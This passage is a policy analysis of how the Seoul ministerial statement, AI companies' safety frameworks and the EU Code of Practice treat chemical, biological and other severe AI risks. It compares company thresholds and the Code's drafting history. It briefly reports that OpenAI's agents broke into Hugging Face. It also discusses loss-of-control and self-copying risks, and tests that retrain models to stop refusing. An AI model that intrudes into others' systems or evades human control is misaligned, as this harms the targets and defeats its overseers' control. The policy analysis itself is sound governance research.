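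They also left out possession, transport and transfer. A model that only helped someone smuggle a finished weapon across a border would be outside the literal wording, unless smuggling counts as part of acquiring or using the weapon. They left out nuclear weapons too, which the resolution covers. Neither text mentions radiological weapons, though the resolution's preamble mentions the security of radioactive sources.

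The resolution can also apply to AI companies. It defines a non-state actor as any "individual or entity" not acting under the lawful authority of a state, which includes private companies as well as terrorist cells. The national laws it requires should already forbid companies from helping anyone acquire these weapons. Those laws also determine whether releasing a chatbot that later answers a terrorist's question counts as help, and rules on accomplices usually require some knowledge or intent.

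Governments could go further without a new treaty. The resolution requires them to control "related materials", which include technology on their national control lists, so a state could add certain AI models to its list. The ministers in Seoul proposed nothing like this. They affirmed the importance of their existing obligations, but added the phrase "in accordance with each state's obligations", which accommodates governments outside the treaties, such as Israel, which had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not ratified it.

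### What happened to the shared thresholds

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France. Computer Weekly put it more strongly, announcing that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines on AI risk", although it also noted that the statement lacked specificity. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told the magazine that international agreement on such red lines was "vital".

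Even agreed thresholds would not automatically have stopped a release. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set the thresholds above which they would not release their models, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". A model could cross a government's threshold because it would give real help with a biological weapon if it had no safeguards. Its developer could still release it after deciding that the safeguards made the risk tolerable.

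The closest thing to a joint proposal came from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that study and test advanced AI. The network grew out of the Statement of Intent that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls the network's founding document. The first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were not among the first members.

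The International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The EU's AI Office coordinated the text with the United Kingdom, according to the European Commission, and the members planned to discuss how to take it further before the summit in France. In it, the institutes recommended that risk assessments lead to action, for instance by measuring a risk against "tolerance levels or thresholds", but they did not propose any thresholds of their own.

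The institutes also did not name chemical or biological weapons. They suggested that assessors might concentrate on "prioritized risk domains", chosen by severity, likelihood or how well society could withstand the harm. Biological weapons might well qualify because of their severity, but the institutes left that choice to each member.

American, British and Singaporean experts ran the network's first joint test on a Meta model. The test covered general academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, but again not weapons, according to a NIST (2024) fact sheet on the network's launch. The fact sheet mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security only as work for a new taskforce of American agencies. Governments may have found it easier to test for weapons knowledge at home, since the test questions can be sensitive and a joint exercise would mean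 sharing them among ten governments.

The February 2025 Paris summit did not produce shared thresholds. Sixty-one countries signed its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, as Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports. They called for open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI, and for narrower digital divides between countries. The statement does not mention chemical or biological weapons.

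China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to DW (2025). US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation would deter innovation. The British government objected partly because it thought the statement did not deal adequately with national security. It had earlier promised to keep leading the work on thresholds, which the statement was supposed to follow.

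The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India made economic and social development its main theme, which The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a deliberate widening of the agenda.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) sets no thresholds and does not refer to severe risks or weapons. The word "risk" does not appear in it. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks.

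The official list of 89 endorsers includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Support grew from 28 signatories in Seoul to about 90 in New Delhi, but the New Delhi declaration does not include the content on weapons. Among the main declarations and statements of the four summits, only the Seoul Ministerial Statement names chemical and biological weapons.

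The network of institutes also moved away from particular risks. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

Its members then agreed on several principles of good testing, such as clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, they did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. The ministers' earlier sentence about non-state actors and chemical weapons was a rough risk model.

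The network had just completed its first guidance on best practice when it met in Seoul in mid-2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities. It mentions CBRN only once, in a summary of an article by Canada's institute, which advised evaluators to be as open as possible about their work but to keep their CBRN datasets private.

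## What did companies write in the safety frameworks promised in Seoul?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which severe risks its thresholds would cover. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, and 11 of those 12 named biological risk, usually along with chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Only nine had set capability thresholds, and eight of the nine were American.

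The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In August 2024, METR, the testing organisation that Beth Barnes founded, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the first edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The March 2025 edition covered twelve companies, and the December 2025 edition covered the same twelve.

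### What the frameworks cover

In METR's December comparison, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI cover all four CBRN domains. Meta, Naver and OpenAI cover chemical and biological risks, while G42 and Magic cover only biological ones. Cohere covers none of the four.

Ten companies list cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Eight list some form of autonomy, such as AI that automates AI research, copies itself or escapes human control. The ministers in Seoul had named both weapons and models that evade oversight but had left out cyberattacks, so the companies did not simply follow the ministers' choices.

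METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, although setting thresholds is part of the second Seoul commitment. Nvidia, for example, lists CBRN among its potential risks but does not set a capability level at which it would have to add safeguards.

The other nine frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "if-then commitments", which require the company to respond in a specified way if a model reaches a certain capability. Eight of the nine include conditions for halting a release, while Magic's has conditions for halting development but not release. Naver's framework has no thresholds, but it also includes conditions for halting a release. Biological misuse could therefore stop a release, at least on paper, at nine of the 20 signatories.

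### Signatories outside the United States

Three of the nine signatories headquartered outside the United States have published frameworks: G42, Naver and Cohere. Between August 2024 and March 2025, METR added all three to its comparison.

G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, wrote the most complete of the three frameworks. METR looks for nine elements in a framework, including thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting both development and release, and found all nine in G42's. The company names biological weapons but not chemical ones. It describes its list of risks, biology and cyberattacks, as initial. It plans safeguards for biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that help scientists design molecules such as proteins.

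Naver, a South Korean internet company, mentions "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse. It might withhold a model that helped with such weapons, but it sets no capability threshold, so an outsider can't tell how much help would be too much.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, is the only one of the twelve that left out CBRN entirely. Its framework covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR explains that Cohere emphasises domain-specific risks and does not focus solely on catastrophic ones. This makes some sense because Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason to worry about insecure code than about nerve agents. But METR describes Nvidia's framework in the same way, and Nvidia included CBRN, so the approach alone doesn't explain the omission.

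Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of signatories. Samsung had published one for on-device AI (models that run on a phone or another product instead of in a data centre). METR lists it separately and leaves it out of the comparison.

Zhipu is typical of the Chinese signatories in not having published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that MiniMax and 01.AI had not published one either. The paper counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, so most of the companies without frameworks are from other countries, including IBM and Inflection AI from the United States.

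A company can also have a framework that the public has not seen. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to supply one to the AI Office. Supplying it only to the AI Office would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, which required each company to publish its framework.

### Four thresholds compared

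G42 is the only company based outside the United States with a biological threshold in METR's comparison, if Google DeepMind is counted as American. The table compares G42's threshold with those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's is from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the other three are as METR quoted them in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds, and the table gives the lower one.

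| Company | Whom the model helps | Weapons | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | "An individual with only introductory biology experience", or anyone designing a novel weapon | Biological; known or novel | None in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | CBRN; known and novel not separated | No generative AI |
| OpenAI | "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Biological or chemical; known | "Tools available in 2021" |
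| Anthropic | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Chemical or biological; known, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None in the threshold |

Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources, while the other three companies mostly classify them by their training. For example, a wealthy group of undergraduates would be covered by OpenAI's wording but perhaps not by Google DeepMind's, while a chemist with a doctorate and no money would be covered only by Google DeepMind's.

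OpenAI and Anthropic have a higher threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI's applies when a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when a model connected to laboratory equipment can make a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's applies when a model can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead work on such weapons. G42 has a single threshold for help to novices and the design of novel weapons, and either would trigger its safeguards.

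The choice of baseline matters more as time passes. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its baseline excludes rival chatbots, as Anthropic's did in 2023. Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If existing tools include free chatbots, Amazon's models could provide more help each year without crossing the threshold, as long as the free chatbots improved at the same rate.

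All four companies also rely on words they don't quantify, such as "significantly" and "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's revised policy, argues that the lower threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or one that enables all of them. Evaluators who agree on every test result could therefore still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

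xAI avoided this problem by choosing a number. It will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anyone with access to the test could check the result, but the test measures how reliably the model refuses, not how much it could help. A highly knowledgeable model would pass if it usually refused, whereas the ministers in Seoul wanted to judge models by what they could do without safeguards.

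### How researchers graded the frameworks

The most detailed grading of the frameworks drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, rather than using the Seoul text as its standard. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and organise responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

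The researchers graded what companies had written, not what they did, and looked for arrangements that the Seoul commitments never mention, such as a dedicated risk executive and internal audits. The typical company's score of 18% is therefore not the share of its promises that it kept. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%, and the researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

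Some of the findings bear directly on the commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The companies had promised in Seoul that it would be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep discretion over major steps such as pausing development. The Seoul text also uses "as appropriate" repeatedly.

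Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The researchers observed that the frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. A company can test thoroughly for everything on a standard list and still miss a danger that the drafters didn't foresee.

The other grading efforts are less informative about the commitments. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed criteria but did not apply them to any company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety work as a whole. It gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and ranked Mistral last. xAI failed even though it had published a framework with a numerical threshold for biology and chemistry.

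### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the first safety frameworks to cover CBRN, and both have since revised them substantially. Their thresholds now cover fewer kinds of weapons than in 2023, and Anthropic has weakened its commitment about what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model "high" if it enabled someone with basic training to create a threat or an expert to develop a new one. The April 2025 version keeps only the first case at that level. It is looser about help for experts, which now counts only at the "critical" level and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert develop a new but moderately dangerous poison would have reached "high" under the old wording but would reach neither level under the new one.

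The rule on releases changed less. OpenAI still promises not to release a model that reaches "high" for chemical and biological misuse until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "critical".

OpenAI also replaced the CBRN category with one for biological and chemical capabilities. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories", areas that do not meet its criteria for full tracking. METR left the same two domains out of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies. It cited the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material and the relatively few deaths that radiological weapons would probably cause.

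In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the EU Code of Practice and a Californian law on frontier AI. This document includes the two missing domains, so it covers all four CBRN domains, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework, which tracks two of the CBRN domains, remained the foundation of its approach.

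Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework again in August 2026. Cyber risk prompted the change, rather than weapons. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and its Astra model had come close to the "critical" cyber threshold.

The later changes mostly concern control over the models themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced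 safety cases and was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards. The chemical and biological thresholds of April 2025 appear to have stayed in place.

Anthropic first made its thresholds stricter by adding a second CBRN threshold in March 2025, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4.

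The current policy names only chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold used to cover helping people with basic technical training make any CBRN weapon. It now covers only chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, so a model that helped a student make a crude poison for a single victim would probably fall below it.

The higher threshold changed more. In the 2025 version, a model could cross it by substantially speeding up a state's existing weapons work. Now a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist in the development of a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The new threshold is broader in one respect, because the team using the model no longer has to belong to a state and could be a private group with a few million dollars and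 some recent PhDs.

Part of this wording dates from May 2026. Until then, the threshold referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of the change. Anthropic called the revision a clarification, but it seems to be more than that, because a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace the specialist it lacks.

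The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become weaker. Anthropic previously committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and acknowledges that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". For known weapons, it still promises to maintain at least its existing protections, including automated filters that block dangerous answers. For novel weapons, it will extend those protections to more uses. It recommends that developers also show that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around their safeguards, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself.

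Anthropic promises to delay development or release if it clearly leads its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could therefore cross both weapons thresholds without triggering either promise. In other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

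Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any company could use it, and commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour offer little protection if every company waits for another to act. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, but it allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did.

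The rewrite also added a requirement for Anthropic to publish, every three to six months, an assessment of its models' risks, including the chemical and biological risk that remains after safeguards. If the company decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

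## How did the EU Code of Practice settle on four risks?

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice must always assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. This gives it less freedom than it had under the Seoul commitments. The drafters started with six risks in November 2024, and CBRN stayed on the list throughout. They merged automated AI research into another item in December and removed large-scale discrimination from the mandatory list in March 2025. Critics argued that the March change made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights.

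### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to lead the drafting, chosen partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on models that pose systemic risk.

Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, which was responsible for the list of risks. Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl were its vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, led the work on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the work on how companies should oversee their risk management.

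The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice, and the chairs met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part in the working groups. A consultation before the drafting began drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the November and December drafts drew 354 and 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

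They also worked quickly. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs then had three weeks to read the comments and revise the text. The chairs warned readers of the December draft that unchanged passages weren't necessarily settled, since they might not have got to them yet. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

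The official survey on the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed up to 2,000 characters for each answer about copyright but only 500, roughly 80 words, for each answer about the risks. It included questions about which risks the drafters should add first and how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It had no question about which risks to drop, although participants could call for the whole measure to be edited or removed. The drafters then shortened the mandatory list.

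### How the list changed

The Code itself is voluntary, so "mandatory" here means mandatory for companies that sign it.

| Version | Mandatory risks | Other risks to consider |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Examples include large-scale privacy infringements and risks to public health |
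| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research | Infrastructure and reliability; fundamental rights, such as privacy; any other large-scale harm |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control, including automated AI research | Public health, safety and security; fundamental rights, including non-discrimination; society as a whole |
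| Final text, 10 July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | The same broad types, with more examples, such as concentration of power and public mental health |

Two law firms, Akin Gump in *EU AI Act in Action* and DLA Piper (2024), list the same six risks for the November draft.

The December draft no longer listed automated AI research as a separate risk. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code*, the concern in the November draft was that models doing AI research could greatly speed up AI development and make it unpredictable. The final text still mentions models that create or improve other models, but only as one way in which people might lose control. If a company's models tripled the speed of its research while its staff remained firmly in charge, the November draft would have treated that acceleration as a risk in itself. Under the final text,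 the company would have to ask whether the acceleration could lead to a loss of control.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) still listed large-scale discrimination as a risk. This covered models whose own tendencies caused illegal discrimination against large numbers of people, for example in high-stakes automated decisions, but not deliberate misuse. In March 2025 the drafters moved non-discrimination to a separate list of risks "for potential consideration", alongside privacy and freedom of expression.

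The manipulation risk stayed on the list but became narrower. Gilbert + Tobin report that the November item extended to a loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge, neither of which requires manipulation. The final item covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", and the distortion must target large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The changes to the list were part of wider cuts to the Code. The December draft had 19 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, the March draft had 16 and the final text has 10. Much of this reduction came from merging commitments, so the Code's demands on providers fell by less than the number of commitments did.

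### CBRN in the drafts

The drafters never took CBRN off the list, and their published explanations of the changes do not mention any request to do so. The AI Office promised to keep survey responses confidential, so a participant may have asked privately. In *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, the AI company Hugging Face publicly objected to the selected risks as a group, as it had with the first draft. It wanted companies to be able to focus on "more immediate concerns" instead of predicting the state of the technology years ahead. The objection covered CBRN as part of the list, but it did not amount to a claim that CBRN risks were unimportant.

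The wording of the CBRN item changed. In December it covered "weapons attacks", including cases where a model significantly lowered the barriers for malicious actors in the "development, design, acquisition, and use of weapons". That last phrase nearly matches the White House list of July 2023, including the comma after "design" that is missing from the G7 code and recital 110.

In March they added accidents, so the item no longer required intent to harm. They also extended it to models that make attacks more damaging. For instance, a model might not help more people make a pathogen, but might help those who already could to make a worse one.

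The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is broader still. It covers the release and distribution of weapons "or materials" as well as their design, development, acquisition and use, so it can apply even if nobody has built a weapon. Its term "malicious actors" can also include governments, unlike "non-state actors" in the G7 code and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

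The drafters made some allowance for legitimate science, which the earlier lists had not done. In December they added a note to the CBRN item to protect research and beneficial uses. They later removed the note, but a recital in the final chapter encourages companies to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

In the final text, CBRN also moved from second place to first, ahead of cyber offence. The drafters did not explain the new order, which has no effect on what companies must do.

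### The reason the drafters gave

Samwald and colleagues justify the four risks in a single sentence in Appendix 1.4. They based the list on five broad types of risk, considered the nature and sources of systemic risks, and took into account "international approaches pursuant to Article 56(1) and recital 110" of the AI Act.

International approaches explain why CBRN was a candidate, but not why the final list contains these four risks. Recital 110 also attributes concerns about bias, disinformation and privacy to international approaches, so the recital alone gave drafters no reason to remove discrimination. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) also notes that the recital's examples are not a closed list.

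The December draft is more informative because the chairs published the considerations they had used. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it could happen quickly, be irreversible or be caused by a small group. CBRN risks meet all three of these criteria. An engineered pathogen spreads quickly, the deaths it causes are irreversible, and a few people could release it.

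The chairs also used three practical considerations:

- Coverage: major international texts sufficiently recognise the risk. The examples were the G7's Hiroshima code, the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, a UN advisory body's interim report and a study by the OECD.
- Assessability: the company that develops a model can meaningfully assess the risk.
- Established practice: AI companies, scientists or others have already shown that someone can assess at least some aspects of it.

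The choice of international texts was not entirely neutral, because Bengio helped lead the drafting and had also chaired the scientific report, which was one of the four texts. The consideration about established practice favoured risks that AI companies already tested for, such as CBRN, which had been in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI since 2023.

Even so, the practical considerations cannot explain the final list. The chairs were using them in December, when discrimination was on the mandatory list. By March, the chairs had removed the considerations from the text because such considerations could change and might depend on a company's circumstances.

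In March, the chairs emphasised the part of the Act's definition of systemic risk that requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. They wrote in the third draft that they had sharpened the list to focus on such risks. This focus explains the removal of discrimination from the list much better than international approaches do, since small, less capable models can discriminate too.

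The definition also requires that a risk can spread across the value chain. Discrimination meets this condition easily, and the December draft gave the example of a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems. CBRN risk fits it awkwardly. The drafters seem to have been stricter about the condition that CBRN risk meets and discrimination doesn't.

The drafters could defend this with two arguments that they did not make in Appendix 1.4. The danger from weapons is much greater, and a definition is easier to satisfy if an attacker can use any of the thousands of products built on the same model. The appendix specifies CBRN as one of four risks that apply automatically, so signatories don't have to decide whether it meets every condition.

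The list stayed in the Code, although the AI Office had questioned whether it belonged there. In a box in the December draft, the Office suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place, because "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code.

### The research available to the drafters

Researchers were studying systemic risks during the drafting, but their work could not settle which risks should be mandatory. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, for instance, drew on the Act's own examples, so it was not an independent check on them.

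*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that companies and regulators could take. The researchers collected the measures from the literature and asked the experts how effective and technically feasible they thought each one was. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN, and discrimination and bias.

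More than 60% of the experts agreed with each of three measures in all four risk areas the survey covered: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. Experts also included these three most often in their preferred combination of measures, and more than 40% chose each.

These figures measure opinion, not results, and 76 people is a small sample once split among several specialities. The survey also covered how to reduce risks rather than which risks matter most, so it doesn't support choosing CBRN over discrimination. If anything, it slightly favours the critics of the March draft. The experts thought that assessments and audits before release would help across the risk areas studied, including discrimination, which suggests that a model's developer can help reduce it.

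### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament objected that the March draft had made risks to fundamental rights optional. Their objection had some basis in the law, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights by name. Some companies and governments, by contrast, wanted a shorter or lighter text.

The drafters eased the requirements in March. They dropped numerical performance indicators, which they thought companies could game, and a fixed six-monthly cycle of re-evaluation. They also limited the requirement for companies to publish their safety frameworks to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

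Considering risks to fundamental rights became almost optional in the March draft. In December, signatories had committed to considering a list of additional risks. Under the March draft, they still had to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee from their model, as long as it was specific to high-impact capabilities. But a company could decide for itself whether discrimination met that test, and the new heading, "for potential consideration", gave it little reason to check.

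The chairs replied in their notes to the March draft that some of the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed" by the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and two EU laws on digital services and markets. They added that the Code left room for companies to assess more risks in future, which would avoid locking in too small a set.

This reply reflects a sensible division of labour. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan knows what data it feeds in and whom it turns down, while the developer of the underlying model may never see any of this. The bank is therefore better placed to find out whether the whole system discriminates. With CBRN misuse, there may be no company between the developer and the user, so if a would-be poisoner asks a chatbot for help, the developer is often the only one who can prevent it from answering.

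The reply works less well for bias that comes from the model itself. The bank can measure unequal results, but it usually can't retrain the model, and many other companies may be building on the same one. When the March draft came out, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, similarly argued that regulators set safety standards for a car engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses it. If she is right, leaving discrimination to the makers of AI systems means that each company building on a model has to check for the same fault.

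The existence of other laws also can't be the whole reason, because other laws cover chemical and biological weapons too, including treaties and the national criminal laws that Resolution 1540 requires. The drafters would need to argue that those laws punish attackers but don't make anyone test a model, whereas the Act's rules on AI systems require checks in advance. That would be reasonable, but it concerns systems rather than models, which was the critics' worry.

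### What remains of the duty

The final text partly addresses the critics' objections. The drafters removed the words "for potential consideration", and Measure 2.1 now requires signatories to identify systemic risks in addition to assessing the four specified ones. Signatories must list risks that could be systemic, based on the five types in Appendix 1.1: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must then analyse the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic.

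Appendix 1.1 has a long list of examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. After the March draft, the drafters also added the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the model capabilities that might be a source of systemic risk. They did not say whether the objections had prompted these changes, but the timing suggests they had.

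A signatory must therefore consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. Suppose a company finds that its new model favours male applicants when it ranks CVs, and that its older and weaker models do the same. It could conclude that the problem is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and Samwald and colleagues treat that specificity as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. The chairs' explanation from March would support the company's conclusion. The company would then have no duty under this chapter to analyse the problem further.

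The same company would still have to treat CBRN as a systemic risk and analyse it, even if it believed that its model offered no more help with a nerve agent than the previous one. So the drafters answered the complaint that companies could skip fundamental rights entirely, but not the complaint that these rights have a lower status than the four specified risks.

The chairs wanted this boundary to be firm. In a statement accompanying the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They suggested, among other remedies, that the Commission state clearly that the duties apply only to risks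 "specific to the frontier of capabilities". That would make it even easier for companies to leave discrimination out.

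## What must a provider do about CBRN risk under the EU Code?

A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must treat CBRN as a systemic risk of every model the chapter covers. Before release, it has to work out how the model could contribute to a CBRN attack or accident, test the model's abilities, compare the results with tiers it defined in advance and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must then justify that decision to the AI Office. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a release.

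Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How a provider assesses the risk

Under Measure 2.1, CBRN always counts as a systemic risk, so a provider can't drop it from the assessment by arguing that its model is bad at chemistry. The provider can still make that argument later, when it estimates the size of the risk.

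Measure 2.2 requires the provider to develop scenarios for each risk. One CBRN scenario might involve a person with little training who plans a poisoning with a chatbot's help. Another might involve a careless researcher who follows a model's bad advice and causes an accident. The provider decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

The scenarios affect how hard the tests are. In Samwald and colleagues' final text, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. Clever prompts may be enough if the imagined attacker is a lone amateur, but testers must also try retraining the model to stop refusing if the attackers include programmers who could do so. A company could make its tests easier by imagining only amateurs, although the Code limits this by also requiring state-of-the-art techniques.

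The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as work that goes beyond best practice. A company that only copied its competitors' biology tests would therefore not meet the "state of the art" standard.

Measure 3.1 requires the provider to gather information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as scientific papers, incident databases, expert interviews or studies of rival models. Like the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Code gives no baseline for measuring uplift, so a provider could include its competitors' chatbots in the baseline it chooses.

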